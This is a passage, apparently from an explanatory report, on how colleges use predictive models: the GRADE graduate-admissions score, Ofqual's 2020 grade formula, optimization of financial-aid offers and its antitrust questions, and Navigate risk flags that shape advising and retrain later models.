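Comparing scores and rejections by group would have tested the criticism. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have made this comparison in seven years of use.

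Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until December 2020, when its creators gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland and graduate students criticized the system on Twitter. The department replied in a tweet, preserved by the AI Incident Database, that it had phased GRADE out and was aware that such systems could encode bias. UT Austin's Graduate School told Texas Standard, a radio news program, that the department had stopped using GRADE early in 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but only the maintenance problems explain why the department stopped using GRADE months before the criticism.

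### Checking a machine reader

The problem GRADE addressed remains, and dropping test requirements has made it worse for undergraduate colleges, whose admissions offices used to sort large pools into manageable groups by test score. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims have tested replacing test scores for this sorting with a learned model, which uses a wider range of application data to decide which files to review together.

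A college considering such a model will probably hear that it agrees with human readers about as often as they agree with each other. GRADE came fairly close to that standard. Its score was within 0.2 points of the human score on 40 percent of files, while two human reviewers were that close to each other 50.3 percent of the time. The program at St George's agreed with its panel very well, but agreement shows only that a model can stand in for the readers, not that the readers were fair.

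How a college uses the score also matters. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, told Inside Higher Ed that a rejection from the algorithm "will inevitably bias the way you look at it." In the 2026 experiment, scores barely changed admissions officers' decisions, but those officers read the whole application. GRADE's reviewers could finish with most files in about four minutes, and a score that determines how long reviewers spend on a file can affect the outcome even if it doesn't bias their judgment.

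The two models in that experiment ranked most applicants differently because of one extra year of training data. Under a system like GRADE, many applicants would get a full review or a quick check depending on which years of data the analysts happened to use.

The most useful check is to give some low-scored files a full review with the scores hidden. GRADE's department could have done this for 100 of its 413 low-scoring applicants, picked at random, in 33 hours. If the committee had then wanted to admit three of them, the department would have estimated that it had lost about 12 good applicants among the 413. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 35, and 35 would be a lot in a year when the department admitted 92. Testing whether the lost applicants come disproportionately from one group needs a larger sample, or several years of small ones.

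### Grades from a school's past results

GRADE judged applicants partly by what had happened to others from the same university. In the summer of 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, applied a stronger version of this idea to a whole year group. Because of the pandemic, the government had canceled exams, including the A levels on which universities base their offers, and told Ofqual to oversee a replacement.

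Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject, and ranked their students. The grades were generous, and using them unchanged would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a year, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual also worried that some schools had been more generous than others, which would be unfair to students whose teachers had been strict. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of Parliament that relying on teachers alone might also have worsened the disadvantage of poorer students (*Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*).

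Ofqual's formula therefore predicted how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. It started from the school's results in that subject in earlier years and adjusted them if that year's students had stronger or weaker earlier grades. The school's students then received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a school has 20 physics students, and its past results predict no A* grades, two As and six Bs. The teacher has proposed an A* for the top student and As for the next four. The top student gets an A, the second keeps her A, and the third, fourth and fifth get Bs. A brilliant student at a school that has never had an A* can't easily get one, because her own record affects the prediction only as part of her class's average.

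Ofqual knew that the method would not work for small groups, so it relied more on teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past and present entries. Students in small classes therefore benefited more from generous grading by teachers than equally good students in large classes did.

The formula lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. The figures only partly support the common conclusion that it penalized poorer students in particular. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports adjustments of similar size across social groups overall, though they were larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. The formula most clearly disadvantaged strong students in large classes at schools with weak records,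 whose losses don't show in averages by social group.

Ofqual's accuracy test had a similar weakness. On 2019 data, the formula put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a student whose offer requires an A loses it with a B.

The week after students got their results, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and accepted the teachers' grades instead. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said the process had produced more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve (Williamson (2020), in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*). Students received the higher of the two grades.

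The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the episode across the United Kingdom, where all four nations had used statistical models and then abandoned the results. The regulators had checked that gaps between groups did not widen, but few people had looked at individual results before release. The regulators expected appeals to catch the mistakes, but students were making decisions about their futures on the day the results came out. The review concluded that public anger over grades far from the teacher's prediction was foreseeable, and that the checks should have included such cases.

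Before decisions go out, an admissions office whose model uses an applicant's high school can pull the files of applicants with the best grades at the schools with the weakest records and have someone read them without seeing the score.

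## Using predictions to set financial aid offers

Colleges also use yield predictions to decide how large a grant to offer. If grant size is one of the model's inputs, an aid office can change it, score the applicant again and see how much the predicted chance of enrolling changes. A mistake at this step changes the price a family pays, and the family sees only the offer letter.

Alex Engler's 2021 Brookings report, *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, is the most detailed public account of the practice. Engler interviewed developers and attended vendors' software training. He estimated that at least 700 American colleges were buying enrollment algorithms.

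### From a prediction to a price

The work has two stages. Analysts first estimate each admitted applicant's chance of enrolling at each possible grant, and then choose the set of grants with the best predicted result. Let T be tuition, g an applicant's grant and p(g) her estimated chance of enrolling with that grant. A college that wants the most revenue chooses every applicant's g to maximize:

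expected net tuition = sum over all admitted applicants of p(g) × (T − g)

A college that wants the largest class leaves out the second factor and maximizes the sum of p(g).

Suppose tuition is $30,000 and the college can offer a grant of $10,000. An affluent applicant has a 20 percent chance of enrolling without the grant and a 35 percent chance with it. Expected revenue from him rises from 0.20 × $30,000 = $6,000 to 0.35 × $20,000 = $7,000. A low-income applicant has a 50 percent chance of enrolling without the grant and a 60 percent chance with it, so expected revenue from her falls from $15,000 to $12,000. A college that maximizes expected revenue gives the grant to the affluent applicant.

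The grant pays for itself only if it raises an applicant's chance of enrolling by at least half, because the college collects $30,000 without the grant and $20,000 with it. The low-income applicant's chance would have to rise from 50 to at least 75 percent. Her interest in the college counts against her, because most of the money would probably go to a student who would have enrolled anyway.

The formula also leaves out the cost of teaching. If an extra student costs the college $8,000 a year, the affluent applicant is worth 0.20 × $22,000 = $4,400 without the grant and 0.35 × $12,000 = $4,200 with it, and neither grant is worth making. A college can ignore this cost for a while if it has empty seats and teachers already on the payroll, but not if it would have to hire. In that case, it should ask its consultant which situation the model assumes.

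### Budgets, class size and composition

Colleges add limits to the formula. A budget limit keeps the sum of p(g) × g, the college's expected spending, under some total. A class-size limit keeps the sum of p(g) between the number of students the college needs and the number it can house. A composition limit might require Pell grant recipients to make up at least 20 percent of expected enrollment, so the sum of p(g) over Pell recipients must be at least 0.20 times the sum over everyone.

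*JANOS* (2019), a paper on software for such problems, gives a typical setup in which the university knows each applicant's SAT score and GPA, has a total budget of $2,000 per applicant, and can offer any one person between $0 and $25,000. Other limits keep the answer realistic. Sugrue, in *An Optimization Model for the Allocation of University Based Merit Aid*, points out that a college probably can't fill a class of 1,000 by giving full scholarships to everyone with an SAT score above 1500.

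In 2021 most colleges still did the second stage by hand, according to Engler. A consultant might propose $5,000 for the bottom third of applicants by grades and test scores, $10,000 for the middle third and $15,000 for the top third, run the plan through the yield model, adjust it and run it again. Software can compare thousands of plans. One vendor, Othot, had automated the search, and by default its product looked for the smallest amount of aid that would keep enrollment steady.

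### Adding graduation or need

The basic formula counts one year of tuition and leaves out the student's chance of graduating, which a grant can also affect. The next table adds invented graduation rates for the two applicants. It assumes that graduates pay for four years, that everyone else leaves after one, and that the college renews the grant each year.

| | Affluent, no grant | Affluent, $10,000 | Low-income, no grant | Low-income, $10,000 |
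|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of enrolling | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Expected net tuition, first year | $6,000 | $7,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance of graduating, if enrolled | 80% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Expected net tuition, whole stay | $20,400 | $23,800 | $33,000 | $35,400 |
| Expected graduates | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Over the whole stay, the low-income applicant's grant gains the college $2,400 instead of losing it $3,000, because it keeps her enrolled longer. The affluent applicant's grant still gains more, $3,400. But if the college wants the most graduates, it should fund the low-income applicant, because her grant adds 0.19 expected graduates and his adds 0.12.

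A need rule directly changes who gets a grant. Suppose the college can afford only one grant and must fund applicants with financial need first. Its expected first-year revenue from the two applicants is then $18,000, compared with $22,000 if it funds the affluent one. Over their whole stay, the expected revenue is $55,800 with the rule and $56,800 without it. The rule costs the college $4,000 in the first year but only $1,000 over the whole stay, and an aid director can present the $1,000 figure to a budget committee.

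Xiao, Wang and Zhang (2025) took this longer view for a state university. They estimated students' chances of enrolling and of graduating at each scholarship level, then chose the awards that maximized revenue over the students' whole course of study. The graduation estimates are the weak part of any such model, because a college must wait years to check them.

### Out-of-state scholarships at a public university

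Researchers at the University of Washington ran the best-known public test of setting aid automatically. Aulck, Nambi and West set merit scholarships for out-of-state freshmen, who pay more than residents, at a large public university that they do not name (*Increasing Enrollment by Optimizing Scholarship Allocations Using Machine Learning and Genetic Algorithms*, 2020). The scholarships did not depend on financial need. Outside consultants had designed the awards in earlier years and did not disclose their methods.

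The team trained seven kinds of model on data from 72,589 people who applied from 2014 to 2017, using 108 inputs from applications and federal aid forms and leaving out race and gender. They chose XGBoost, which had a c-statistic of 0.85. That figure overstates how well the model would work for setting aid offers, because the records included applicants whom the university had rejected, and a model can raise its c-statistic by identifying people who could not have enrolled.

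For the second stage, the researchers ranked the 9,479 students admitted in 2017 by academic record and split them into 20 equal groups. Everyone in a group would get the same award, and no group could get less than the group below it. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on breeding, to look for the best award schedule. The software generated 1,000 random schedules, predicted enrollment under each one and kept the best 100. It refilled the pool by swapping parts between those schedules and changing some awards at random, and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

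The software applied the university's limits as penalties. If a schedule exceeded the budget, the software multiplied its predicted enrollment by the square of the ratio of budget to spending. A schedule that would enroll 1,300 students but exceed the budget by 10 percent would be scored as if it enrolled about 1,074, and the software would probably choose a cheaper one.

The software counted a student as enrolling if the model gave her at least a 22 percent chance, rather than adding up probabilities as in the formula above. This was the cut-off at which predicted and actual totals matched in past data. Under this rule, raising one student's chance from 21 to 23 percent added one predicted student, while raising another's from 30 to 50 percent added none. A search that uses this count will tend to spend money on students just below the cut-off.

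The winning schedule relied on small awards, so administrators halved the minimum scholarship, which created awards worth only 4 to 8 percent of tuition. The university used a version of the schedule for students entering in 2018 and kept the method afterward. In 2018, 14.8 percent of admitted students enrolled, compared with 10 to 12 percent in earlier years and the model's prediction of 13.9 percent. The new yield was 2.8 percentage points, or 23.3 percent, higher than a 12 percent yield. That is about 265 more students if the university admitted as many as in 2017.

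Yield rose, but the conclusion that the new awards caused the rise is an inference. Every admitted student got the new awards, so there was no comparison group, and the consultants' earlier schedules had changed too much from year to year to serve as a baseline. The researchers write that the causal question needs more study, perhaps with a controlled experiment.

Even the size of the rise is uncertain. In a later analysis of the same class, the team used the records of 8,177 admitted students, of whom 1,030 (12.6 percent) enrolled. That rate is only slightly above the old maximum, and the gap between it and the rate first reported is equal to most of the reported gain. The later data cover only students with available records, so missing students who were unusually likely to enroll may explain the gap.

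That later analysis was also a better test of whether larger awards raised enrollment. Students just above a cut-off between two awards had almost the same academic record as students just below it, so a jump in enrollment at the cut-off is probably an effect of the larger award. Three of the five cut-offs were usable. The team made twelve estimates, varying how many students they included and how they fitted the trend, and only four were statistically significant. All four were at the two lower cut-offs, and one of them was based on 64 students. At the third, where the applicants were academically stronger, the larger award had no visible effect on enrollment. These results are consistent with the search's tendency to give small awards to weaker applicants, but they provide little support for a gain of 23 percent.

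### Optimizing for access at Memphis

In *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* (2022), Phan, Wright and Decent criticized earlier work for considering only enrollment and only merit aid. They developed their method in a paper for the Educational Data Mining conference and extended it in that field's journal. They used data on the 7,564 domestic freshmen who were admitted to the University of Memphis for fall 2020 and had filed federal aid forms. Of these students, 31 percent enrolled.

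Their software starts from the university's current awards, changes one amount slightly, predicts the results and usually keeps the change if it helps. Early on, it sometimes also accepts a worse schedule so that it doesn't get stuck. It scores each schedule by a weighted sum of goals, including enrollment, net revenue and unmet need. Unmet need is the cost of attendance minus what the family is expected to pay, any Pell grant and the university's own grants, which leaves roughly what a student must borrow or earn. The table shows three simulated results.

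| Goals in the formula | Enrollment | Net revenue | Average unmet need | Grant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment only | +32% | +29% | +$3,320 | +48% |
| Enrollment and unmet need | +17% | −26% | −$403 | +191% |
| Enrollment, unmet need and revenue | +8% | +7% | +$825 | +16% |

The choice of goals matters far more here than the choice of algorithm. When the formula rewards only enrollment, the university enrolls many students with large financial gaps to cover. Also rewarding smaller gaps reduces revenue by a quarter.

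Phan and colleagues also found seven schedules that changed the budget by between −0.4 and +7 percent while slightly raising enrollment and revenue. All seven moved money from merit to need, cutting merit awards by 2 to 18 percent and raising need-based grants by 93 to 227 percent. The need-based increases are large because those grants started small. The published changes imply that they made up only about 9 percent of the university's grant money, and that the least expensive of the seven schedules would raise their share to about 25 percent.

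The headline claim that these schedules more than double "accessibility" deserves less weight. The measure counts expected enrollees who receive some university grant and still have unmet need above a threshold. A student who would have enrolled with no grant and a $12,000 gap therefore starts to count if the university gives her $1,000, although nobody new has enrolled. This probably accounts for most of the increase, because in one of the seven schedules accessibility rises by 105 percent while enrollment rises by 1.3 percent. Some other schedules cut the grant budget by 20 to 30 percent and still raise accessibility by about 110 percent.

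The yield model is also open to doubt. Its c-statistic of 0.96 is far above the 0.85 in the Washington study, and its most important input by a wide margin was money from other sources, typically loans. Students usually finalize their loans at the college they have chosen, so this input may partly reveal the outcome, as the total number of terms does in a dropout model. Memphis's figures all come from simulations and have not been tested on a later class.

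Very little other evidence exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026), a review of the field, found only these two empirical studies of aid optimization. Its summary of the Memphis study mentions the 32 percent rise in enrollment alongside schedules that raise spending by up to 7 percent, but that rise comes from a different schedule, which needs 48 percent more grant money.

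### Who loses when the models work

Engler argues that a well-designed system will tend to find the smallest grant each student will accept, and so lower average aid. Vendors market their products in similar terms, and one promises the "minimum amount of aid necessary" to meet a college's goals. Othot's case study of the New Jersey Institute of Technology reports 173 additional freshmen with no corresponding rise in aid. EAB credits itself with a 33 percent rise in net tuition at a college it calls Aster University, where the discount rate fell from about 22 to about 16 percent.

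If the list price didn't change, the Aster figures imply that the average student went from paying 78 percent of it to paying 84 percent, which is about 8 percent more. The rest of the increase in revenue would have come from enrolling about 23 percent more students. A case study can't show whether the software caused either change, and vendors choose which clients to write about.

Smaller awards do not always mean less aid. In the Washington study's 2018 data, 83 percent of admitted students received a scholarship, so the university was spreading its money widely. Engler accepts that leveraging could move some students to colleges that offer them more, and that the data needed to settle whether it lowers aid are not public. He thinks it probably does, because a college knows much more about an applicant than she knows about its other offers. His inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured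 the effect across colleges.

Stephen Burd, who writes about college finance at New America, has argued for years that the competition for well-off students draws grants away from students who need them. The $30,000 example shows how a revenue formula can produce that result without anyone intending it. At Memphis, however, the formula moved money toward need even though it also gave weight to revenue. Which way the money moves depends on how strongly each group responds to a grant and on the goals the college sets in the software. EAB told Engler that it considers diversity, access and academic profile along with revenue, and Southern Mississippi said it wanted the savings for needier students. A trustee can check such claims by asking for average grants by income band before and after the college began using the software.

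Engler's other main concern is students who enroll at prices they can't keep paying. A yield model counts any student who enrolls as a success, even if she leaves in debt a year later. Of the students who started college in 2019, 61.1 percent had finished six years later, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Unlocking Student Success* (2026). Engler cites a study in which an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised the odds of graduating by about 0.9 percent, and need-based aid had a much larger effect. In the same study, an extra $1,000 of unsubsidized loans lowered low-income students' chances of graduating by more than 5 percent.

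These figures support putting graduation into the formula, but they do not show that leveraging causes dropouts. Students with larger loans often differ in other ways, and a college that gave smaller grants might still graduate more people if it spent the savings on advising. Cohodes and Goodman found that a merit-based tuition waiver in Massachusetts even lowered completion, because it drew students to weaker colleges than they would otherwise have attended.

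A college can test this with little effort by comparing, in its own records, the share of students in each band of unmet need who return for a second year. It can then count how many newly enrolled students its aid formula has placed in the bands with the lowest return rates.

### Learning from past awards

All of these calculations depend on p(g), the estimated response to a grant. It is the hardest of their inputs to estimate from past records, because colleges don't award grants at random. The 2018 out-of-state class shows how this affects the data.

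| Scholarship, as a share of the largest | Students | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,378 | 17% |
| 18% | 900 | 14% |
| 36% | 4,025 | 12% |
| 64% | 916 | 11% |
| 86% | 504 | 8% |
| 100% | 454 | 6% |

The students offered the largest scholarships probably enrolled less often because they were the strongest applicants and had the most offers from elsewhere, not because the scholarships drove them away. A model that includes grades and test scores can correct for some of this, but not for things the university never records, such as a rival's offer. Where a formula bases awards entirely on academic rank, the university can separate the effect of money from the effect of rank almost only for students near the cut-offs.

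The Washington team's model used tuition minus all grants as its only price input, so it treated a dollar of merit scholarship like a dollar of federal grant. Students with federal grants are poorer, and their choices differ for reasons other than price. Some of the estimated response to a scholarship may therefore reflect differences between richer and poorer families.

Past awards also don't show how students would respond to grants larger than the college has offered. Suppose a low-income applicant has a 5 percent chance of enrolling with any grant up to $10,000, because she still couldn't pay the rest, and a 60 percent chance with $14,000. At $30,000 tuition, the larger grant would raise expected revenue from $1,500 to $9,600. If the college has never offered such students more than $10,000, its records will suggest that aid doesn't affect their decisions, and the software will give them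 nothing. Engler describes a similar problem involving race. If Black applicants need more aid than white applicants before it changes their decision, an optimizer may estimate that aid has little effect on them and send the money elsewhere. Each year's awards then become the next year's training data, which creates the same feedback effect as in recruitment mailings.

Ondrus's *Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning* describes one way around the problem. The Northern Alberta Institute of Technology, a Canadian polytechnic, trained a yield model on data from before it introduced entrance awards, then compared actual yield under the awards with the model's predictions. The difference estimates the awards' effect, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the job market or a competitor's prices. The researchers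 considered withholding awards from a control group but thought it inadvisable under the rules they work with.

A randomized test is still the clearest way to measure how aid affects enrollment, if a college can justify running one. If a university adds $1,000 to the offers of a random half of 8,000 admitted students, the difference in yield between the halves has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm an effect of the size the Washington study reported, but not to distinguish the effects of different small awards. Engler suggests an easier check, in which staff set a random selection of awards without the algorithm and compare them with the awards set using it. This won't measure how students respond to money, but it may catch awards that no aid officer would have approved.

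### Shared vendors and antitrust

In April 2025 the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and their antitrust subcommittees wrote to the eight Ivy League universities about apparent collusion on tuition, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairmen Jordan, Grassley, Fitzgerald, and Lee Demand Information from Ivy League Schools* (2025). They also asked for documents on the use of algorithms in aid calculations, and in June the House committee subpoenaed Harvard, accusing it of withholding material (Harvard Magazine's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas Harvard Over Tuition Costs* (2025)).

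Politicians were sharply divided over the House investigation. Democrats called it a "sham", as May (2025) reported from the June hearing in *US House Republican Ivy League collusion probe a 'sham,' Democrats say*. NAICU, the private colleges' association, described the hearing as largely partisan in *House Hearing Examines Allegations of Anticompetitive Behavior by Elite Universities*. The Century Foundation discussed tuition discounting in its testimony, *Lowering College Costs Requires More Federal Investment, Not Less*, but warned that proposed cuts to federal aid would raise prices at the colleges most Americans attend.

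On October 1, 2025, the chairmen wrote to the vendors EAB, RNL, the College Board, Oracle and the software company Ellucian, asking about their pricing algorithms and the applicant data behind them, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025). In the letter to EAB, the House and Senate Judiciary Committees (2025) said they were examining whether enrollment software lets colleges engage in "algorithmic collusion". They did not accuse EAB of a violation.

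For example, two colleges might each charge $30,000 and compete for a student who will choose the cheaper one. If both offer her $5,000, each has an even chance of enrolling her and expects $12,500. If one raises its offer to $6,000, she will go there and pay $24,000. Each college therefore has a reason to outbid the other, and her grant grows. But if both always use the same vendor's formula, and it sets the grant at $5,000, she pays $25,000 wherever she goes, even if the colleges have never spoken to each other. The lawmakers argued that antitrust violations can occur this way, when competitors delegate pricing to shared software, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

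Sharing a vendor doesn't produce this result unless the vendor also shares data or rules between competitors. According to PYMNTS, EAB reports having data from over 350 clients and as many as 200 variables, and RNL has nearly 2,000 client institutions. These client counts are much larger than the 150 and 300 that Engler gave for the same firms' enrollment algorithms in 2021, probably because they include clients for other services. A firm with 350 clients could fit a separate model to each college's records or one model to all of them, and the second approach raises much harder antitrust questions.

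Courts have so far dealt with older methods of coordination among universities. A judge dismissed a tuition collusion suit against 40 universities, according to PYMNTS. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let another suit proceed against 32 universities over early decision. Early decision applicants promise to attend if admitted, usually before they can compare aid offers. Law360's *Mass. Judge Lets Early-Decision Antitrust Suit Proceed* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against the universities' consortium and two application providers that allegedly facilitated the scheme. The EDU Ledger's *Early Decision Antitrust Case Against Dartmouth and Other COFHE Members Moves Forward* (2026) identifies the consortium as COFHE.

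The suit is not about algorithms, but early decision affects the aid formula in the same way as an applicant's strong interest. An applicant who has promised to enroll has a nearly 100 percent chance of doing so whatever the grant, so a college that maximizes net tuition has no reason to offer her one. The dismissal of the application providers may encourage aid vendors, though a company that only passes on applications has less influence on pricing than one that recommends the grant.

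A college can reduce its exposure by asking the vendor to state in the contract whether its model uses other colleges' records, whether the same consultant advises the college's direct competitors, and whether the vendor knows what those competitors plan to offer. The college should also keep a record of the awards its staff changed. If they have never changed one, the college will find it hard to argue that it sets its own prices.

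## Putting risk flags in front of advisors

An advising score usually has no effect until an advisor looks at it, whereas an aid formula can change what a student pays without anyone speaking to her. The score's effect therefore depends heavily on what the advisor sees, believes and decides to do.

### What the advisor sees

Staff can find the score in three places in Navigate, according to EAB's *Using Navigate Analytics to Inform Data-Driven Planning* (2022), a set of training slides. A dashboard shows how support needs vary between majors, which managers can use to divide caseloads. A search tool lists current students at a chosen level of support need, so that an office can contact them all. Each student's profile shows the level and some of the factors behind it.

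The slides use two biology majors, Alex and Jamie, to argue for the score. Both have a 2.5 GPA and 30 credits after their first year, but one graduates and the other leaves. An advisor who looks only at grades and credits can't tell them apart, but a model with more inputs might. Still, when one student graduates and the other leaves, a model with a c-statistic of 0.82 ranks the pair in the wrong order 18 percent of the time, and probably more often when their records are as similar as these.

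The color an advisor sees depends on settings the college may never have discussed. By default, Navigate shows success scores below 33 percent in red and those from 33 to 67 percent in yellow, according to an EAB document on risk bands. Nora's score of 65 would be yellow under these defaults but red at the college in Watermark's example. EAB also offers a setting called "Terciles". If this puts a third of students in each band, as the name implies, a third will be red even at a college where hardly anyone leaves.

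Advisors can also misread the factors on a student's page. EAB marks each one as positive, neutral or negative by comparing the student with an average student from the college's past records. A negative mark next to "High School GPA" means that Nora's high school grades lower her prediction, not that they caused her trouble. Nobody can change those grades now.

### What an advisor can do

Advisors usually start by contacting the student, and either a risk score or a single event can prompt them to do so. Georgia State's system had more than 700 triggers, such as a poor grade in an early course, according to WGBH's *How One University Used Big Data to Boost Graduation Rates* (2016). Among political science majors, 75 percent of those who got an A or B in their first course in the subject graduated, compared with 25 percent of those who got a C.

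Getting students to reply can take much of an advisor's effort. In meeting notes from Georgia State's advising trial, Schechtman and colleagues counted 166 reasons advisors gave for telling students to make an appointment. Of these, 109 were low engagement, such as a missed appointment.

An advisor can also refer the student to another office, which works best when the alert identifies the problem, such as an unpaid bill. Georgia State looks for students with good grades who are about to lose their classes over a small debt and gives them grants averaging $900. Barshay and Aslanian report that it made more than 13,000 such grants in six years.

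A change of courses takes more judgment. One Georgia State advisor let a student who was uneasy about a math course withdraw and take it in the summer. Another student wanted a break from math, but the advisor pressed them to take it that fall because they needed the credits. The advisor gave opposite advice in response to the same complaint and noted a sensible reason each time.

A change of major has the largest consequences and is the hardest to evaluate. EAB's *Navigate Case Study Compendium* (2020) describes a campaign that helped students choose a major if they were undeclared and unlikely to finish. The reported result is that 19 more students enrolled in a career planning course, which is weak evidence of whether they chose well.

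### Major Explorer

Navigate included a tool for this decision, described in UW–Milwaukee's staff help page *SSC Campus (Users) Major Explorer*. The software started from the student's GPA and credits, which affected her risk in every major. It then used her coursework to estimate her skill in areas such as the humanities, science and business, and compared those skills with the demands of each major. It rated each major red, yellow or green and listed her current major at the top for comparison, followed by the others, best matches first. A student with Cs in biology and As in English might see her own major in yellow above a list of green alternatives. Clicking on a major showed related careers and hiring figures.

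The ratings are too coarse to guide a student's choice of program. Suppose a nurse earns $80,000 a year, a respiratory therapist $69,000 and someone without a degree $45,000, and that students who don't finish their program leave without a degree. A student with an 80 percent chance of finishing respiratory therapy has expected pay of $64,200 in that program. Nursing offers her higher expected pay only if her chance of finishing it is above 55 percent. With the default settings, students with a 40 percent chance and students with a 65 percent chance would both see a yellow rating. The student may also want to be a nurse for reasons other than pay.

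This tool raises a concern about race because of the racial gap in Navigate's flags. If Black students are more likely to have a red mark next to a science major, and the next screen lists safer majors, advisors will probably suggest that more of them leave science. Experts told The Markup that this design was likely to push Black students out of science, math and engineering.

A college should also check which tool it has, because the name Major Explorer now refers to something different. At Buffalo State, it is a survey that students take to find majors that fit their interests. It was previously called My Major, according to *Navigate*, a guide for the college's staff (Hudson, 2025). Students can save majors to discuss with an advisor but can't use the tool to change their major, according to Buffalo State's *Major Explorer*.

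### Whether anyone has measured steering

The claim that Navigate steers Black students out of science is an inference from how the software works and from what faculty said about it. Measuring any such effect would require comparing Black students whose advisors used the tool with similar Black students whose advisors did not, but The Markup's records contain only counts of flags.

The closest study measured changes of major but did not compare racial groups, so it doesn't show whether Black students changed majors more often than White students. Chen and Upah (2020), in *Data Analytics and STEM Student Success*, studied first-year engineering students who had not yet declared a specific program. They matched students whose advising drew on predictive analytics with similar students whose advising did not. Students advised with analytics were more likely to change majors, and the study detected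 no effect on choosing a program of study. Matching can't rule out that advisors used the analytics more with students who already had doubts about engineering.

A racial gap in who leaves science does not prove that advisors steered students out. Black and Latino students leave science and engineering majors more often than White students with the same family background and high school preparation, as Riegle-Crumb, who co-wrote *Does STEM Stand Out*, explained in Campus Technology's *Racial Disparities in STEM Graduation Rates* (2019). A college that found such a gap after buying Navigate might have had it before.

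Georgia State's figures also don't show what advisors would have recommended without the software. In 2019 Black students made up more than 40 percent of the university but only a third of its nursing graduates, and almost half of its graduates in respiratory therapy, the field Keenan Robinson moved into. Renick told Barshay and Aslanian that the number of STEM graduates had doubled since the university adopted analytics, and that better support such as tutoring had helped more students finish the hardest majors. The university also argues that faculty choose the nursing students, and that the software only predicts their decision a year or two early. It says that students the nursing program rejects now graduate at a much higher rate.

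Changing majors can be good for a student. *Major Re-selection Advising and Academic Performance* compared 219 students who changed majors after receiving advice with 206 who changed without it. Semester grades rose among the advised students and fell among the others. The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and grades can rise because the new courses are easier, but the result is a reason not to treat every suggestion to change majors as harmful.

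A university could measure steering by hiding the risk ratings for majors from a random half of its advisors for a year. Suppose 600 Black students are majoring in science, with 300 assigned to each half of the advisors, and about 20 percent normally leave science each year. The difference in leaving rates between the two groups would have a margin of error of at least six percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable in a single year. Several universities would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

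Some universities have decided not to risk showing these flags to advisors. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County instead uses predictions to give students extra support in courses they may fail. Its associate provost, Robert Carpenter, told Times Higher Education, in *Minority students ‘may be penalised’ by learning analytics shift*, that the tools were not reliable enough to avoid flagging students who would have done well.

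### How advisors' actions change the next model

Whatever advisors do with a flag ends up in the records that train later models. Two invented cases show how this can go wrong.

Suppose a college flags any group whose predicted failure rate is 35 percent or more, and retrains its model every year on the latest students. In one group of 100 students, 40 would fail without tutoring. The college flags the group and tutors everyone in it, and only 30 fail. The next model therefore predicts 30 percent, so the next year's students get no flag and no tutoring, and 40 of them fail. The flag then returns and the cycle repeats. Over two years 70 students fail, compared with 60 if the tutoring had continued.

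A longer history slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the model uses the last ten years of records, the average drops by one point for each year of tutoring. The college would tutor the group for six years and then stop for five.

Standard accuracy checks can also mislead. The first model predicted that 40 students would fail, but only 30 did, so it looks too pessimistic even though it was right about the risk before advisors intervened. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a mathematical example in which naive updating makes a better model appear worse.

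The college can avoid this by recording who received help and predicting what would happen without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a predictor of the outcome without the tool stays the same when analysts retrain it. In the example, that prediction would stay at 40 percent, and the group would keep its tutors. To make this prediction, the college needs data on some recent students who did not get help. If it has too few tutors for everyone near the threshold, it can get this data at no extra cost by choosing at random which of them to help.

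In the second case, the model predicts whether students will finish in their chosen major. Suppose it predicts that 40 percent of 100 flagged students will not, and advisors persuade 25 of the 100 to switch majors. If 40 percent of the remaining 75, or 30 students, also fail to finish in their chosen major, the recorded failure rate is 55 percent, even if all 25 who switched graduate. If the advisors did no better than chance at picking whom to move, 15 of those 25 would have finished in their first major.

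The retrained model gives similar students worse scores, and advisors may respond by moving more of them. The table assumes that the number they move rises in proportion to the predicted failure rate.

| | Predicted failure | Moved to another major | Leave from the rest | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of 100 | 40% | 25 | 30 | 55% |
| Second group of 100 | 55% | 34 | 26 | 60% |
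| Where it settles | 64% | 40 | 24 | 64% |

When the model predicts a 64 percent failure rate, it is perfectly calibrated, and retraining doesn't change the prediction. But only 40 percent of the students would have failed if advisors hadn't moved anyone to another major. An auditor can find the problem by counting students who changed majors separately from students who left. This problem could arise in practice because the University of Central Florida's support levels estimate what a student needs to graduate in her current major.

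If a student like Robinson leaves nursing at Georgia State before he can apply to the program, the university never learns whether he would have been admitted. It therefore can't use his record to test the prediction that led him to leave.

### The theory of predictions that change outcomes

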